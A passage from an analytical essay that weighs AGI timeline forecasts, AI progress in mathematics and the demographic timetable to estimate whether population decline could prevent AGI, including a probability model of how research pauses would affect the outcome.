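Anthropic has tested AI's ability to make some of these choices by taking difficult moments from real research sessions and comparing Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude matched the researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. Choosing the next step within a project is easier than deciding which project is worth several years, but machines are improving at a task that Jones assigned to people.

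### Mathematics as a test case

AI has made the largest difference in mathematics. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months. That is more than were resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the most in a single year was four. One of the 32 was the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with internal Claude models on 20 November.

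AI also solves problems in bulk. In October, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the papers contain complete solutions and another 27 percent settle special cases. It very roughly estimates the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so even at $1,000 per attempt, the total would have been about $4 million, enough to employ about thirty mathematicians for a year at $130,000 each.

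If the rate at which mathematicians solve major problems measures their effective effort, that effort has grown many times over within a year. A world with these AI models and half as many mathematicians would solve far more problems than the world did in 2024.

Other fields may not follow as quickly. Mathematics needs no laboratory, and a computer can check a finished proof. The models solved fewer than one in ten of the problems they attempted, which does little harm when failures are inexpensive and easy to recognise. The same failure rate would be more expensive in chemistry, where an attempt can mean carrying out a synthesis.

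Mathematical proofs also don't immediately produce new technology. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) knows of no direct practical use for any of OpenAI's October results. He still expects uses to emerge once people have understood the new ideas, because mathematical progress eventually advances the rest of science and technology. Unless AI also takes over understanding and applying the results, a shortage of people able to read them could itself limit innovation.

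### Laboratories, hospitals and factories

Most of this evidence concerns work that people do at a computer. None of the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI or the mathematics count covers tasks such as mixing reagents, keeping cells alive, building prototypes, or recruiting patients for trials and following them. If a trial has to follow its patients for five years, faster analysis at the end saves very little time.

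Machines have long done some laboratory work. Aghion and colleagues mention that automation has helped with genome sequencing and the exploration of chemical reactions. AI can also reduce the number of experiments by predicting which ones will fail. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) notes that AI may help medical researchers speed up progress against diseases such as cancer. But as AI gets better at choosing experiments, carrying them out becomes a larger part of the remaining work.

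Aghion and colleagues separate cognitive from physical productivity. In one of their examples, AI improves itself until its intelligence has no limit, but output may still not explode because production also requires physical tasks. Output does explode if the AI can work out how to keep making physical work more productive, unless natural laws impose a limit. By analogy, the growth rate of cell cultures could still limit the speed of research in a laboratory run by highly intelligent machines.

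AI research depends less on laboratories than most fields do. Its experiments are training runs and tests on computers, which AI agents already monitor well. It needs physical work mainly for the factories, data centres and power plants that supply its computing. A shrinking population could therefore slow medicine or materials science considerably but affect the search for AGI much less. AI research still needs people largely to supervise, choose what to pursue and write the difficult code. Even with half of today's scientists, the world would have more than four million people to recruit for this work.

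## AGI forecasts set against the demographic timetable

Population decline can prevent AGI only if research effort starts to fall before AGI arrives. The heads of AI companies expect AGI decades before the world's population peaks. A panel of outside forecasters expects it around the time of the earliest projected peak, and Hanson expects it almost a century after that.

### Current forecasts and what they mean by AGI

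Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, defines "minimal AGI" as an AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI would cover the whole range of human thinking, including the invention of new scientific theories. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, he gives a 50 percent chance of minimal AGI by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later. Only full AGI as he defines it could do essentially all research, and it would arrive between 2031 and 2034 if minimal AGI arrives in 2028.

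In October, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis had said three to five earlier in 2026. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can work out general relativity.

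Company leaders have reasons to sound optimistic, but their recent forecasts haven't been far wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Advances that company leaders expected within six months mostly took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast is off by the same factor, AGI will arrive by about 2035.

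Scott Alexander counts AI as AGI once it is intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. In *My AI Opinions*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in 2026, he gives a 25 percent chance of this by 2027, 50 percent by 2034 and 75 percent by 2045.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more cautious, with a median date of 2040 for full automation (Patel 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). He gives only a 10 to 20 percent chance that within three years AI will start improving itself very rapidly without needing more computers. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he expected AI to take about 30 more years to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely. If he means the same thing by full automation, his forecast has moved about 15 years earlier in less than two years. His opponent in the 2026 debate, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, thinks it slightly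 more likely than not that AI will fully automate AI research in 2027. Earlier in 2026, his median for that was the end of 2028, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

The most systematic forecast comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90 percent of professionals on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost. The median expert gives an 80 percent chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, expect it in 2047.

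These dates assume that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying their probabilities by the 80 percent chance that it does gives a 40 percent chance of AGI by 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the chance doesn't pass 50 percent until around 2058.

The panel may be too pessimistic about the pace of AI progress. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress the most, and that experts had underestimated it too. The panel's experts predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

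Forecasters also revise their AGI dates in response to news. FutureSearch tracked well-known forecasters and found that many moved their dates later during 2025, while everyone who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier.

### Hanson's much later date

In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson gives a median of about 2150 for a machine that matches or exceeds most people in every intellectual domain, and says he is "pretty sure it won't be in the next thirty years". The forecast probably dates from about 2022, although the website where it now appears has a 2026 copyright notice. It comes from a magazine feature, and another contributor's answer, Return's *When will a human level AI be built?* (2022), belongs to the autumn 2022 edition. Hanson also cites GPT-3 and DALL-E as examples of impressive new AI.

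His scepticism comes partly from experience. He left graduate school for Silicon Valley in 1983 because AI seemed close to human level, and he now says that similarly impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He prefers to look at how much the economy pays for AI compared with human workers, a share that had long been tiny and was rising very slowly.

That was a reasonable measure in 2022, but it gives little warning when spending triples in a year, as OpenAI's spending on computing has.

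Hanson also thought brain emulations, detailed copies of human brains running on computers, were slightly more likely than language models to reach human level first. Emulations would need great advances in brain scanning as well as computing, which helps explain why he ties AGI to innovation across the whole economy.

### When research effort would start to fall

Research effort could start to fall while the population is still growing. The world's births peaked around 2014, so the number of people turning 25 should peak around 2039. Overcoming Bias adds that young people innovate more and that Africa, the last region with high fertility, probably innovates less. A rising share of people doing research could postpone the fall until well after the population peaks.

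The decline would also be slow at first. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) projects that the population in 2100 will be only about 9 percent below its peak 36 years earlier.

| Year | AGI forecasts | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Kokotajlo: AI research fully automated (slightly more likely than not) | |
| 2028–2029 | Hassabis: AGI | |
| 2031–2034 | Legg: full AGI, if minimal AGI arrives in 2028 | |
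| 2034 | Alexander: median for AGI | |
| 2039 | | Number of people turning 25 peaks |
| 2040 | Erdil: median for full automation | |
| 2047–2050 | Forecasting Research Institute: medians, if AGI arrives this century | |
| 2056 | | Earliest projected population peak |
| 2064 | | Peak projected by IHME |
| Mid-2080s | | Peak projected by the United Nations |
| 2100 | | About 9 percent below the peak, in IHME's projection |
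| 2150 | Hanson: median for AGI | |

The AGI forecasts of Hassabis, Legg and Alexander barely overlap with the demographic timetable. The expert panel's forecasts do overlap with it, since they imply a chance of about 52 percent that there will still be no AGI in 2056, and about 29 percent in 2085.

### Four views of whether AI makes the question irrelevant

In *Slightly Against Underpopulation Worries* (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), Alexander grants that fewer people will mean less innovation but thinks the effect is small compared with the growing difficulty of finding ideas. By his rough estimate, science needs ten times as many researchers every century to keep its pace. Without that growth, innovation would fall to 10 percent of its present rate by 2100, and a 30 percent drop in population would only lower that to 7 percent.

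Jones's equations support the general point, though with a constant population they give a fourfold slowdown over a century rather than a tenfold one. But Alexander's comparison stops in 2100, when the decline would only just have begun. A population that never stops shrinking limits the total number of ideas people will ever find, which a comparison of yearly rates in 2100 can't show.

His main argument is that "2100 is not a real year", because he expects AI, or failing that, genetic engineering for higher intelligence, to have transformed the world by then. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance that neither will do so this century and doesn't think that scenario deserves much thought. That may be sensible for someone deciding what to worry about, but that scenario is the only one in which population decline could prevent AGI.

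The economist Scott Sumner is less sure about AI but reaches a similar view. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, he compares AI to a horizon beyond which nobody can forecast any social trend, including births. AI progress might slow dramatically, billions of robots with human-level intelligence might do almost every job, or superintelligence might change the world in ways we can't imagine. He leans slightly towards thinking that superintelligence won't come soon. But robots that could do almost every job would already amount to AGI, so only a dramatic slowdown would leave time for population decline to matter.

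Sumner says he has no idea what fertility would look like in a world run by robots. Cheap help might make large families attractive, or entertainment might become so good that people had even fewer children. This uncertainty matters less here because population decline can hinder AGI only in a world that doesn't have it yet. Projections that ignore AI are a reasonable guide to that world, unless weaker AI also changes family life greatly.

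In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill gives a 35 percent chance that growth stagnates this century. He bases this on slower population growth, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, and the limited room to expand education and the share of people who work as researchers. His estimate is hard to reconcile with the expert panel's 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100, unless growth stalls first and AGI then restarts it.

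He also worries that a society stuck at a dangerous level of technology for centuries could destroy itself. That would make a delay to AGI permanent. If technology had stopped advancing in the 1920s, for example, the world would have kept burning fossil fuels without any good replacement. People might give up a dangerous technology instead, but giving up coal in 1920 would have been very hard.

Hanson is the only one of the four who thinks innovation will probably halt before AGI arrives. He estimates that AGI needs as much innovation as a growing world would produce by 2150, but that a shrinking world will produce only about as much as a growing one would by 2097. Anyone who agrees with him about births but replaces 2150 with Erdil's 2040 reaches the opposite conclusion, so his pessimism depends more on his view of AI than on his view of population.

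### Multiplying the chances

Population decline can prevent AGI only if four conditions all hold. AGI must not arrive before research effort starts to fall. The population decline must last and must reduce research effort. AI short of AGI must fail to make up for the missing people. And AGI must require more research than a shrinking population would ever do.

The table assumes that effort starts to fall in 2065, about when IHME expects the population to peak. Each chance is conditional on everything in the rows above it. The early forecaster resembles Alexander, the middle one follows the expert panel, and the late one resembles Hanson.

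| | Early forecaster | Middle forecaster | Late forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AGI by 2065 | 10% | 40% | 90% |
| The decline lasts and reduces research effort | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| AI short of AGI doesn't fill the gap | 50% | 50% | 70% |
| AGI needs more research than remains | 50% | 30% | 60% |
| **All four** | **0.75%** | **1.8%** | **11%** |

The 30 percent is a judgement. Fertility will very likely be below replacement for the next two centuries, but the decline would have to continue long after that, despite every government's efforts and every community that still has large families. Raising the estimate to 60 percent would double all three results.

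The chance that AI doesn't offset population decline is also a matter of judgement. Research per person has to rise by only 0.5 to 1 percent a year to make up for the decline. Ordinary automation might achieve that, but the rise would have to continue indefinitely.

The last row is based on the forecasts. The panel's figures imply a 40 percent chance of no AGI by 2065 and a 20 percent chance of none by 2100. Halving in 35 years corresponds to a 2 percent chance each year that AGI arrives, if it hasn't already. If effort then shrinks by 1 percent a year, the chance that AGI never arrives is 14 percent, or 40 percent if ideas also get harder to find. The table uses a figure near the middle of that range.

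The late forecaster's chance of no AGI falls from 90 percent in 2065 to 50 percent in 2150. This implies a hazard, the yearly chance that AGI arrives if it hasn't already, of about 0.7 percent. The early forecaster's chance of no AGI falls from 10 percent in 2065 to perhaps 7 percent by 2100, which is within Alexander's range and implies a hazard of about 1 percent.

The middle forecaster's 1.8 percent is probably too high, because it includes the possibility that nobody could ever build AGI, which wouldn't be the result of population decline. If the middle forecaster puts that possibility at 10 percent, as Davidson did, the chance that AGI is possible but hasn't arrived is 30 percent in 2065 and 10 percent in 2100. The hazard is then about 3 percent a year, and the final result falls to about 0.6 percent.

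### Why the chances depend on each other

The early forecaster could easily get a much smaller answer. Judging by AI's progress in 2026, they might put the chance that AI fails to replace missing researchers at only 10 percent, and the chance that AGI needs more research than remains at 5 percent. Multiplying these by the other two chances gives 0.015 percent, or about 1 in 6,700, which is 50 times too low by the table's figures.

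If the world still has no AGI in 2065, something has probably gone wrong with AI, so forecasts for that world shouldn't rely on today's expectations. Alexander's reasons why AGI might arrive late include a shortage of computing power, difficulty improving beyond the best human examples, and an inability to keep learning from experience. Any of these would also make AI a worse researcher. He attributes the chance of AGI after 2045 mostly to "residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

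This is also why the early forecaster has a lower hazard in 2065 than the middle one. Someone who was almost certain that AGI would come by 2040 should be very surprised not to have it in 2065 and conclude that it is much harder than they thought. The middle forecaster would be only mildly surprised, and the late forecaster wouldn't be surprised at all, so Hanson's answer hardly changes when he takes the dependence into account.

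Birth rates may also depend on AI progress. If robots could do much of the work of raising children, fertility might recover. Such robots are less likely if AI progress is slow, so population decline is more likely to last if AGI is late.

Even if AI progress stopped tomorrow, researchers would still have the systems of 2026. Those systems would raise the limit on how much knowledge a shrinking population could accumulate, but would not remove it.

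AGI might also be delayed for reasons that don't make AI worse at research. For example, robots might improve too slowly to build enough power plants and chip factories, or governments might ban the most capable systems while allowing weaker ones. AI could then make up for much of the shortage of researchers, and the 50 percent in the table would be too high.

The same problem arose in a well-known forecast, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, which multiplied the probabilities of many steps together. A critic objected that two of the steps, cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production, were strongly correlated. The reply was that each probability already assumed success at the other steps, and that the estimate for chip production would otherwise have been much lower than 46 percent. Assuming success at the other steps is the right method, but it is difficult because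 people find it hard to imagine a world in which several of their beliefs have already failed. A long list of steps also tends to produce a small number whatever the subject.

### Slowing AI on purpose

Hanson's warning about slowing AI on purpose is correct in principle, since any delay leaves less time for research before innovation halts. How much this matters depends on how long the delay lasts.

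Current proposals would slow or pause AI development for years rather than centuries. Kokotajlo's Plan A would replace the race between AI companies with roughly a decade of slower, more open development. Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, wants companies to pause progress in algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026). A ten-year pause beginning in 2027 would end in 2037, 19 years before the earliest projected population peak.

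The next table shows the chance that AGI never arrives if a pause starts immediately and research effort stays constant for 30 years before shrinking by 1 percent a year. It uses the deliberately harsh assumption that the pause stops all progress towards AGI.

| Hazard without a pause | No pause | Ten-year pause | Hundred-year ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 27% | 30% | 61% |
| 2% | 7.4% | 9.1% | 37% |
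| 5% | 0.15% | 0.25% | 8.3% |
| 10% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.7% |

A ten-year pause adds at most about three percentage points. The real effect would be smaller, because chips would keep improving during the pause and researchers could do other work that later helps with AGI. A century-long ban would be far more serious, because much of the world's remaining research would take place during it.

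People's views on pausing also tend to follow their AGI forecasts. Kokotajlo and Christiano want to slow down because they think superintelligence could be a year or a few years away. If they are right, the hazard is well above 10 percent, and a ten-year pause would have almost no effect on whether AGI ever arrives. Hanson thinks AGI is distant, which gives him the most reason to worry about a delay but also makes a pause now less necessary.

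The downside of a pause must also be weighed against its benefits. Alexander thinks a very good safety team with years to work would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre team in a hurry. Even for someone who believes the hazard is only 1 percent, the table shows a much smaller downside to a ten-year pause.

A temporary pause risks becoming permanent. If governments kept extending it for several generations, a smaller and older society might have few people who knew how to build advanced AI. But countries would find it difficult to agree on even a short pause. Alexander gives only a 15 percent chance that, if the United States approached China about a pause today, the talks would produce one that satisfied both countries and most AI safety researchers. For a ban to last until population decline became a serious obstacle, governments would have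 to enforce it for several generations while AI hardware grew cheaper.
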